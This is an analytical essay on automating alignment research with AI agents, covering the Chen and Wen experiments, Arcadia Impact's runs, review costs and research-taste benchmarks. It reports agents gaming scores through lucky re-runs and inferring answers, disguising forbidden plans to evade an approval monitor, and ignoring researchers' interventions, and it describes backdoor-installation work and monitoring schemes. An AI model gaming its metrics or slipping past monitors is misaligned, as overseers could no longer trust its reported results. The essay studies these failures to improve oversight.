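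The researchers then tested the chosen methods with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for several turns, trying to provoke the failure. An AI judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Petri is a harder test than another benchmark because its scenarios are new and the researchers had not used it to choose between methods. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

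But the improvement could be much smaller than the benchmark scores suggest. Chen and colleagues looked more closely at two failures, prompt injection and deception, using an audit in which a perfect score is 1. The best method for prompt injection lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to 1. The best method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the agents had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. A team that looked only at the benchmarks would have thought deception was closer to being solved than prompt injection.

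Most of the improvement in the audits also came early. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking did about as well as the winner on deception and nearly as well on prompt injection. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question, since they audited only four methods for each of the two failures. If the pattern is general, though, it limits what a team gains from running more agents on the same benchmarks, because after a certain point the score keeps rising but the model's behaviour in new situations doesn't improve much.

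Two longer runs used models closer to the size that companies deploy, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents, with eight processors apiece, spent a week on each model trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. They used Petri itself to measure progress, and the average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger. Fixing one problem rarely made another much worse.

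On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt did more than twice as well as the winner on the combined safety measure, but it failed the researchers' checks because it made the model less helpful, causing it to refuse too many harmless requests. The same problem accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. On the larger model, the winning attempt came 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 attempts beat it.

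### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method under the same rules as the agents, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team then implemented each idea, trained the model three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

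The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake that idea. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and made progress on every benchmark. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

The researchers don't regard this as a direct contest. A person wrote down one idea and never saw how it did, whereas the agents could see what went wrong and try again. The first attempt at training a model seldom works, and under this scoring a small mistake in the settings was enough to produce a zero. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of that many scores will usually be partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

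Anthropic's summary of the experiment reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while people closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, whereas the human figure averages all six human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

Those two methods for deception were also very similar. The small model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra when asked plainly, but it may answer differently if the user offers a $200 tip for the answer they want to hear. Both methods collect the model's answers to plain questions and train it to give the same answers under pressure. The human researcher concentrated the training on questions where pressure had changed the model's answer. The agent instead added pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one,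 so that the model could learn to correct falsehoods without learning to contradict everything.

The agent's addition is clever, but most of the idea had already been published, which was typical. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique. The winning version first pushed the model's internal activity away from sycophancy so that the model would write better answers to train on. When Chen and colleagues restricted agents to plain imitation of good answers, the agents closed at most 6% of the sycophancy gap, compared with 26% when they could choose any kind of training.

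In two further runs, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the audits, the surprising method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So the agents can move away from standard approaches when they have to, but doing so doesn't reliably produce a better result.

For a small team, it may not matter much whether the agents have original ideas. Leike argued for automation on the grounds that the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them. Many of those projects consist of making a published idea work on a particular model. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

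### A slightly weaker model trains a stronger one

In the work described so far, the agents were far more capable than the models they were fixing. A safety team will eventually want help fixing a new model that is more capable than any it can already use. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to fix. That version had received some initial training on material about alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

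Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the type of training. It worked on all ten failures together, with Petri as the score, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests or suspect more often that it was being tested. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets.

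This is the most important result in either experiment for a team inside an AI company, but also one of the easiest to overrate. Sonnet 5 was aiming at the same audit that produced the 65%, while Anthropic's production training also has to address problems outside the ten, such as political bias. Training aimed at a single audit can score close to training that covers much more. Chen and colleagues say that the finding doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

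The gap in ability was also small. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and Opus 4.8 scored 158. The result is encouraging for a team that wants to use this year's model to supervise the next one, if the next one is only a little better. It is much weaker evidence about a model far ahead of its supervisors, which is the case weak-to-strong supervision was meant to represent.

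### How far this supports the first premise

The first premise holds for tasks that can be scored automatically. Within days, agents found training methods that worked on data they had never seen and on larger models than the ones they had practised on. Their ideas were at least competitive with those of experienced researchers. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic and its fellows programme and concerns Claude, but the code for both experiments is public, so other groups can repeat them.

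The only evidence from production models is that one method made no measurable difference to Sonnet 4 and one training set did well on a single audit of an unfinished Opus 4.8. Neither result shows that a small team could hand the post-training staff a method and expect it to work.

The experiments suggest that s in the speed-up formula, the agents' speed on the tasks they take over, can be very high, but they don't measure p, the share of a safety team's work that consists of such tasks. Most alignment problems have no single score to improve. Anthropic called weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation" and cautioned that the agents' success didn't make them general-purpose alignment scientists.

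Wen and colleagues see a possible way around this. If agents discovered a method of weak-to-strong supervision that worked on every kind of task, people could act as the weak teachers and use it to train AI systems to judge research that has no automatic score. Their imperfect judgements would be enough. This depends on methods that work on scorable tasks also working on the others. So far, one of two methods failed to transfer from chat to coding. The researchers could detect that failure because they had correct answers for the coding tasks, but they might miss a similar failure on a task without an answer key.

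Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that research on hard-to-supervise tasks will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or agents do it, and that the agents' errors will probably be harder to find. On these tasks, human judgement is wrong in a consistent way, so approval doesn't show that the work is correct. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a limit on their own results. They chose failures with public benchmarks partly so that they could test fixes without relying on somebody's opinion.

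The paper lists several things it did not establish, even within scorable research. The benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in use. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive the long reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that companies now use on their models. The methods may have harmed abilities that the three capability tests don't cover. The strongest researchers at AI companies, with more time and better incentives, might also have produced better ideas than the 28 participants.

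Slow tests may also limit the agents. They could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train and the tests were quick. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each test for them would take days. Chen and colleagues expect that progress on such failures could fall behind progress in capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Other failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve.

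## The cost of checking what the agents did

Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 training methods. Before a team builds on any of them, someone has to check whether the agent did what it reported and whether the score is good evidence that the method works. An agent may run a different method from the one it describes, or get a good score by luck. The second premise, that the team can tell good work from bad, depends on how often these problems occur and how much of people's time it takes to catch them.

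### Cheating in the two Anthropic experiments

Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to game. For the coding task, they mixed programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the answers. But the agents learned to group the programs by the model that wrote them and check which groups were more often correct. Agents also trained the same method with many random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, then kept the model that happened to do best and used it to train the next one.

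None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, or that agents would work out test answers from the scores, and when the researchers fixed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions hardly helped, because under any practical cap the agents just used them more carefully. A cap of about ten over hundreds of hours of work did suppress the cheating, but it was too strict to be practical.

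Chen and colleagues enforced stricter rules and found much less cheating. After each run, an AI monitor read the full record of every agent's work, including its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious records. This process flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had re-run the same method hoping for a better score. In ten, it had copied a benchmark's format into its training data while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved proposals. Some cases fit more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat of something that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

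The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might be. But the count includes attempts that failed or that the agent abandoned, so it overstates the damage from the cheating that was caught. It shouldn't be read as a general rate for automated researchers, since Wen and colleagues' agents worked under looser rules and cheated in ways that nobody counted.

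### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes what happened when researchers at a small organisation tried to work out what their agents had done. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents receive a task and a description of the metric. They submit each finding, with a hypothesis and a result, as a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase). A program scores every finding on held-out data and posts the score to a leaderboard. The agents can read one another's work. A run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred findings.

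In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts. A bundle might combine the colour red, a dog and a triangle. Given some of these, a model that had learned the bundle should be able to fill in the rest. The score rose in steady steps. The supervising researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

The Arcadia team found from the logs that an expert who had looked at the run had come away with the wrong impression. One agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public metric as uninformative and started optimising against the held-out one. A third had treated the held-out score as mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, in case one scored well by chance. None of this did much harm to the run as a whole. Arcadia's researchers suspect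 that people who already have a view of a run ask their AI tools to search the logs for what they expect to find.

In another run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, which nobody had intended. They then built harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning doesn't remove. Arcadia rates this as by far the most successful of the three runs, and thinks it went well because the agents could pursue the purpose of the task instead of its score. When the researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents again noticed that the metric was saturated and built harder tests.

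The worst run had the most open-ended task. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had adopted Claude's opinions, and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had discovered that the same text could score 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another, so they kept resubmitting identical drafts in the hope of a higher score.

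The researchers tried to stop the resubmitting. When they told the agents to try new things, the agents made slightly larger edits, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. When the researchers changed the scoring weights, the agents worked out the new ones, held practice debates on local models and concluded that the scores were still noisy. The researchers also supplied a draft that a person had been working on, which the agents submitted and then dropped because it scored badly. These interventions conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score, which the agents kept following. The task had also fixed the conclusion in advance, and Arcadia thinks this may have encouraged the bad behaviour.

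A repeat with a different Claude model, no interventions and 16 hours instead of six had similar results. This time the researcher made the opposite mistake and dismissed the whole run, although some of the work was real. One agent had restarted with a fresh memory, stopped resubmitting its rivals' drafts and begun to gather data from an online forum for alignment research. Then it lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to trying to raise its score.

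These are three runs by one group, so they can't show how often such things happen. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to Arcadia's suspicion about scores. The researchers gave agents six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The goal was a publishable paper, with no benchmark score to maximise, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking in the logs. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them. A noisy score that agents can see and query as often as they like seems to be a large part of the problem.

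### Unreadable reports and mid-run questions

Arcadia's researchers also found that the agents' language became harder to understand as a run went on. Late in the backdoor run, one agent wrote that its submission "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". This presumably made sense to an agent that had spent hours on the problem, but a person who opens the log at that point has to work out what "keying" and "meta" mean before judging whether the experiment was any good.

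Kirgis and colleagues had the same trouble with finished papers. The first versions were so hard to follow that the researchers asked the agents to rewrite them. Even then, one of the experts who graded the results called the writing "dense and heavily hedged" and complained that it often hid what the agent had done. Reviewers therefore need time to work out what a paper found before they can check it.

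Arcadia's researchers question the agents partway through a run. They copy an agent's conversation up to that point and ask the copy to state its current goal in its own words. They also ask whether it would behave differently if there were no other workers, no leaderboard and no single winner. A judge model then rates, from 0 to 100, how closely the agent's stated goal and behaviour match what the researcher wanted. Researchers can also do this after a run has finished.

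Arcadia found the misbehaviour in the concept-teaching run through these check-ins. The agent that was trying for lucky scores openly admitted it, and said it would have stopped much sooner without the competition. But the researchers warn that a model can lie in its answers. A commenter on the post added that the question about competition is a strong hint, so a low rating might reflect the question as much as the run. The commenter thought the submissions were better evidence because they record what the agents did.

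There are hundreds of submissions, and a check-in takes a few minutes to read. A check-in helps reviewers decide which part of the log to open, but it won't help if the agent has something to hide and answers in a way that conceals it.

### How many findings a team can review

If each person on a team of 20 spends half of a normal working week reviewing, or 20 hours, the team has 400 hours of review time a week. At 30 minutes per finding, they can review 800 findings a week, or about four runs of the size Arcadia describes.

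| Time per finding | Findings per week | Runs of 200 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2,400 | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 800 | 4 |
| 1 hour | 400 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 100 | 0.5 |
| 16 hours | 25 | 0.125 |

The number of agents doesn't appear in this calculation. Five agents working around the clock could each complete ten 16-hour runs in a week and together submit about 2,000 findings, two and a half times as many as the 20 people could review. Two agents would be enough to keep the whole team busy, and adding more would only lengthen the backlog. To clear more findings, the team would have to spend more hours on review or less time on each one.

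Thirty minutes is an assumption, but software provides a rough comparison. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers examined 15 pull requests by agents and estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one usable. The average was 26 minutes for those that had already passed the tests, and none of these needed less than 15. The agents were early-2025 models, and repairing code is a different job from judging a research result. Checking research can take much longer. Kirgis and colleagues report that an expert needs days to grade a paper in depth, which puts that work near the bottom of the table.

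A single review may also be wrong. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four software maintainers judged 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of the human-written ones, though some of that disagreement may be about taste. If a team wants two independent opinions on each finding, every number in the table is halved.

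### When checking is cheaper than inventing

Wen and colleagues had a much better experience, and report spending "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. Leike argues that judging an idea is easier than having one, and that was true in their experiment.

Whether it holds elsewhere depends on three quantities. If a person would need 40 hours to produce a finding and 4 hours to check one, and half of the agents' findings are sound, the team spends 8 hours of checking for each sound finding and is five times as productive as it would be alone. If only one finding in twenty is sound, it spends 80 hours for each and would do better without the agents:

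gain = (share of findings that are sound) × (time to produce one) / (time to check one)

Three things made it easier for Wen and colleagues to check their agents' work. The automatic score ranked the methods, so they only had to study a few of the best. An expert could follow most of the methods from a page of pseudocode, and training runs were short enough to test a method on new data the same day. Checking should be similarly easy for other tasks with a reliable score, quick experiments and methods that people can understand. This includes much of the work on well-understood failures, such as jailbreaks or sycophancy.

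Open-ended research looks much worse. The authors who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues could do it in a few days because they had already spent months on the same questions. They rejected both papers. Each agent had produced a few minor findings that interested them, which is little to gain from days of reviewing.

The advantage may not last, even on scorable tasks. Wen and colleagues expect that agents optimising only for results will produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and they suggest training the agents to make their work legible. Nobody in either Anthropic experiment tried this.

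### Frozen write-ups and better records

Chen and colleagues took several steps to make each method quicker to check. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper giving its reasons, sources, data and settings. The system froze this text and attached it to the result, so the agent couldn't invent a better explanation after seeing the result. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. If the agent then edited the code, it had to apply for approval again.

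*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that comparing the write-up with the code is worth the trouble. The paper reports an audit of 96 code repositories written by an automated research system, 28 of which had code that didn't match the write-up. Sometimes the agent had implemented a different algorithm from the one it described, and sometimes test data had leaked into training. In one repository, the agent had credited an improvement to a technique that wasn't in the code. The reported numbers were reproducible in 33 repositories, but eight of those had mismatched code.

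A team that only re-ran the experiments would have accepted those eight because the numbers were right, but any later work based on them would have started from the wrong method. All 96 repositories came from one system, so the rate may differ for other systems.

The main benefit of freezing a write-up is that a reviewer can read a page or two and be fairly confident that it describes what happened. An agent can still run the same method repeatedly, and the description will be accurate each time even though the results differ by chance. Freezing the write-up also can't show that a benchmark measures the right thing.

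A commenter on Arcadia's post proposed going further. The research agent would submit only written instructions, and a separate agent would have to implement the method from them before anything got a score. Vague or misleading instructions would then fail without anyone having to catch them, and people could read the instructions instead of the code. This would use more computing power but less of the team's time, which may be a good trade for a small team.

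Keeping good records also takes little work if the team sets this up in advance. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories and excluded 92 because the report, the code or some of the data was missing. A safety team runs its own agents and can save all of this automatically, so it has no reason to accept work that nobody can re-run.

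### Held-out tests and new data

Chen and colleagues kept the test data away from the agents by storing it under a separate user account that only the scoring program could read. The agents received only overall scores. This prevents an agent from copying the answers, but an agent that can request enough scores can still learn about the answers from them.

The held-out questions also have to differ enough from the training questions. Wen and colleagues included test questions that were harder or came from another source, but in mathematics and coding the agents' shortcuts worked on those too, because they had the same hidden patterns. The researchers concluded that people should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, which is how they had caught the method that failed on coding.

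A hidden test set won't necessarily make agents behave better. The commenter who proposed the written instructions had once asked Claude to write an image-processing program and told it that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test set whose scores it would never see. Claude still used its last 13 submissions to try to improve the score it could see, with variations of the same algorithm and different random seeds. This wasted the submissions, but the hidden set could still show whether the program had improved, which is the more important use of held-out data for a team.

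Lucky results are easier to deal with than leaked data or shortcuts, because the team can train the leading method several more times with new seeds and use the average. This takes computing time but almost no reading, and it would expose most of the 26 re-runs that Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged.

### AI reviewers

AI systems could take over some of the reading if they are given more than the final report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether an AI auditor could detect flaws in automated research, such as reporting only the experiments that did well on the test data. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

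Shen and colleagues built an auditor that reads the code and runs the experiments. It reached the right verdict on both counts for 71% of the repositories, compared with 35% for a general coding agent using the same underlying model. On whether the code matched the write-up, their figures imply that the auditor flagged 39 of the 96 repositories, including 23 of the 28 with mismatches. A team that read only the flagged repositories would save more than half of its reading time but miss five mismatches. A simpler tool caught all 28, but only because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories.

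Judging whether a finding matters is harder. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents then treated them all as about equally serious. The reviewers never recommended the complete rethink the papers needed, at least not in a way the agents acted on. Both papers were bad, so the reviewers' consistent rejections don't show that they would have recognised a good one.

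Simple factual checks went better. In five cases known to the researchers, a subordinate agent made up or misreported a result, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check, found the error each time. Other errors may have gone unnoticed. An AI reviewer may also have the same weights as the agents it checks, and therefore the same blind spots or motives.

### Reading a sample, or asking for less

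A team could read only a random sample of the findings. Suppose five of the 200 findings in a run involve cheating, which is close to Chen and colleagues' rate. A reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 41% chance of reading at least one of the five. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch rare cheating, and it gives the team no information about the particular finding it wants to use.

Random sampling is better suited to checking the AI reviewers. If people read 60 findings chosen at random from a large batch that an AI reviewer has passed, and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty findings in the batch is bad. At 30 minutes each, this takes 30 hours, which a team with 400 hours a week can spare. The people checking must be able to recognise a bad finding, so a larger sample won't help with the hard-to-supervise tasks described in *Automated Alignment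 is Harder Than You Think*.

Reviewers can save the most time by not reading most of the findings. Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods would take 800 hours to review at 30 minutes each, but the main result for each of the ten failures was a single method. A reviewer could spend two full days on each of those ten methods and use only 160 hours. These methods need more scrutiny than an average finding, because ranking by score also favours lucky runs and any cheating that the monitors missed.

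This works when the team can use a score for the first round of selection. For open-ended research, the team could instead require the agents to combine a run's work into one or two claims, with the strongest evidence for and against each. A second set of agents could then try to reproduce the claims before a person reads anything. At 16 hours a claim, 20 people could examine 25 a week. That is a tiny fraction of what the agents could submit, but still a great deal of carefully checked work for a team of that size, if the questions were worth asking.

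## Choosing which research to do

Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, is the ability to tell in advance which projects are worth doing. A team that can carefully check only 25 claims a week has to choose its projects well, or it will spend its checking time on sound answers to questions that don't matter.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) divides research judgement into strategic and tactical judgement. Strategic judgement means choosing a good problem and noticing which odd results deserve a closer look. Tactical judgement means designing experiments that distinguish between explanations, and interpreting ambiguous results. An agent with only tactical judgement might run excellent experiments on an unimportant question.

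Automation makes choosing projects a larger share of a researcher's work. If a researcher spends two days choosing a project, and agents cut the work that follows from 40 days to two, choosing goes from under 5% of the time to half. A bad choice also wastes more effort, because it can occupy a hundred agents instead of one person. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that even if agents took over every task with a numerical score, people would still have to decide which scores are worth raising. They could spend the time saved working out how AI might cause harm, designing new measurements and making sense of surprising results.

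### Good experiments on a given problem

AI systems are already good at tactical research choices when they have a score to aim at. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended research tasks typical of AI development. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

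Sherburn measured judgement by how little computing power a model needed to match the best human attempt at each task. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about 30 times as much. The leading models had doubled their performance on this measure about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores doubled only about every 14.6 months, so their efficiency in reaching good results was improving much faster than the quality of their final results.

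Agents can decide which experiment to run next, which is useful to a team with few processors, but Sherburn chose the problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist at choosing questions and designing studies. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This result may not carry over to alignment, which is very different from political economy.

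### Ten researchers and 92 pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to them, then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. In one question, a team's defences against prompt injection did well on benchmarks but kept failing against new attacks, and the team wanted to know what research would help.

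Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time alignment researcher) and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussing each proposal took about ten minutes in total.

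The first round of scores was almost useless for predicting what another researcher would prefer. When one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, another agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the discussions, a researcher's high-confidence preferences matched those of people outside the conversation 68% of the time. Averaging the two partners' original scores brought no improvement, so the discussions evidently did more than combine their initial views.

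Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A partner can correct either in a minute. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. A small team could hold such discussions before committing its agents to anything, which would take perhaps an hour for every 15 proposals.

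For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs. That left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people would do, they compared the first researcher's scores with those of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The same proposal came out ahead 77% of the time.

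The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The worst scored 41%, and the average was about 52%. General ability seemed to make little difference. Opus 5, which ranked near the top on general tests of agents, scored 51%, while Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%. According to Baig and colleagues, every score except Fable 5's was close enough to 50% to be explained by guessing.

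### How much 92 pairs can show

Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, according to Baig and colleagues, so the ranking means very little. Even first place is doubtful, because the best of 19 models guessing independently at random would be expected to score about 60%.

Some evidence suggests Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and extra effort improved its score by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both settings. However, these tests reused the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent confirmation.

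The human figure is also uncertain. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs. On the other 52, Baig and colleagues put human accuracy at about 70% and Fable 5's at 62%, which narrows the gap from 17 points to 8. Human accuracy also depended heavily on discussion, which the models never had. For proposals answering different questions, with the same requirements for confidence and score gap, agreement was 59% before discussion and 79% after. The benchmark shows that most models are poor substitutes for researchers who have discussed a proposal, but it is much weaker evidence that the best model is worse than one researcher reading alone.

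When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers only 31% of the time, compared with 69% when the questions differed. This weakness matters a great deal for a team that asks its agents for several ways to tackle a question. The models, like the researchers, were told to judge the research itself and not how well it answered the question, but their explanations often relied on the fit with the question anyway. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, but a team could easily try hiding the question too.

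The models also seemed to choose proposals for different qualities than the researchers did. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible or more novel. The models' overall choices closely followed their own ratings of importance, which had little to do with what the researchers preferred. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel, but novelty hardly affected the models' choices.

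A hypothetical tournament illustrates the value of better judgement. Eight proposals, one of them clearly the best, go through three knockout rounds. A judge with Fable 5's accuracy, who picks the better proposal 60% of the time in every round, would choose the best one overall 22% of the time. A judge who is right 77% of the time would choose it 46% of the time, and choosing at random would succeed 12.5% of the time.

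### When the experts may be wrong

All of this treats the researchers' preference as the right answer, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results. The researchers came from two organisations that share much of their culture, and one person supplied the preferred answer for about 40% of the pairs. If that person was biased towards a certain kind of project, a model could score well by sharing the bias.

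Discussion doesn't remove this problem. Baig and colleagues compared the revised preferences with those of people outside the conversation, so the higher agreement wasn't just partners giving way to each other. But people who read the same papers can independently make the same mistake. If the researchers preferred the better proposal in 80% of pairs, a perfect judge would score only 80%, while a model that copied all their mistakes would score 100%.

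So a high score would show that a model could stand in for these researchers, which would save a small team a lot of reading. But the model's ability to choose good research would depend on theirs. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of past judgements, the models often just looked for techniques that a particular researcher liked. That might raise their agreement with the researchers without improving their choices.

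An informal trial gives reason to be modest about people's choices as well. In December 2025, the same group had a model write 40 proposals, picked the two they liked best and entered them in the selection for a real fellowship. The selectors didn't know that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74, and the other came last. Two proposals are too few to show how good models are at coming up with ideas, but either the group or the selectors must have badly misjudged the one that came last.

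*TastyBench* uses citations instead of asking experts. It took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models to reason and ranked them by how fast other papers had cited them. Models then read short descriptions of the methods, without the results, and chose which of two projects was better to pursue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting the ranking, even when asked directly about citations.

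Those models are now old, and nobody measured how well people would do. Citations may also reflect a famous author or a large computing budget. Every paper in the set had been published and cited at least 20 times, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise a project that was going to fail, which is much of what a team needs to know. In alignment, a popular method may also do nothing to make the most dangerous systems safer.

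A better test would be to run both projects in each pair and compare the results. This is practical when a project takes half an hour on one processor, but a team might then skip the prediction and run every project.

### Who should set the agents' directions

In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different direction to start from, which helped greatly. Without separate directions, the agents converged on a few ideas. This is unsurprising, since all nine were copies of one model and would probably rate the same ideas as most promising. A team that starts a hundred copies with the same instructions may pay for the same few experiments many times.

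The ten-failures experiment seems to point the other way. Chen and colleagues gave some agents starting ideas from experienced safety researchers, and these agents did no better than agents that had to find their own approach. Chen and colleagues concluded that current agents may not need expert guidance on this kind of problem.

Both results can be true because the experiments tested different kinds of help. The vague hints in the weak-to-strong experiment contained little expertise, but each sent one agent in a different direction from the others. An expert's idea is supposed to help by being good. In the ten-failures experiment, the agents could reach similar ideas by themselves, as they did on deception, so an expert's idea couldn't add much. Where the agents had started also mattered little after a few hours of getting scores.

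The experiments also used different models and tasks, which may explain part of the contrast. Neither experiment directly compared varied directions written by experts with equally varied ones written by a model. If the model's directions worked as well, a team wouldn't have to write its own.

Agents can also converge later. Those that see one another's scores have good reason to copy the leader, as one agent at Arcadia Impact did when it dropped its own experiment. In the ten-failures experiment, nearly all the methods for sycophancy relied on one published technique. Copying is wasteful if the leader scored well by luck rather than by finding the best approach. Before any training starts, a team could have a program group proposed methods by technique and reject new versions of an idea that already has many. The team could also ask agents for surprising methods, as Chen and colleagues did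 in two of their runs.

For tasks with a score, a few minutes spent giving agents different directions to explore may be more useful than days spent writing them detailed proposals.

### When many trials can replace judgement

Wen and colleagues suggest that diversity may make up for a lack of taste where trials are cheap. Suppose each idea has a chance q of working, and the ideas succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of n ideas works is

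P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose 2% of the ideas from an agent with poor judgement work, compared with 10% of an expert's. With ten trials each, the agent has an 18% chance of at least one success and the expert has a 65% chance. With a hundred trials, the agent's chance rises to 87%, higher than the expert's with ten. Agents that can test hundreds of training methods in a weekend are roughly in this position.

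The calculation depends on the ideas being different. If a hundred trials contain only ten distinct ideas, each repeated ten times, the agent's chance falls back to about 18%. Running many agents therefore makes judgement less important only if the agents try a variety of ideas.

Running more agents can't make up for worse judgement when trials are scarce. A team may get one chance to test a change in the company's next large training run, or have only enough influence to ask the post-training staff for one change a quarter. With one trial, the expert in the example is five times as likely to succeed as the agent. Agents may still help if attempts can be scored and the problem has small-scale versions that need little computing power, since Sherburn found that the best model got more out of limited computing power than experts did. But somebody has to judge whether the small version resembles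 the real one.

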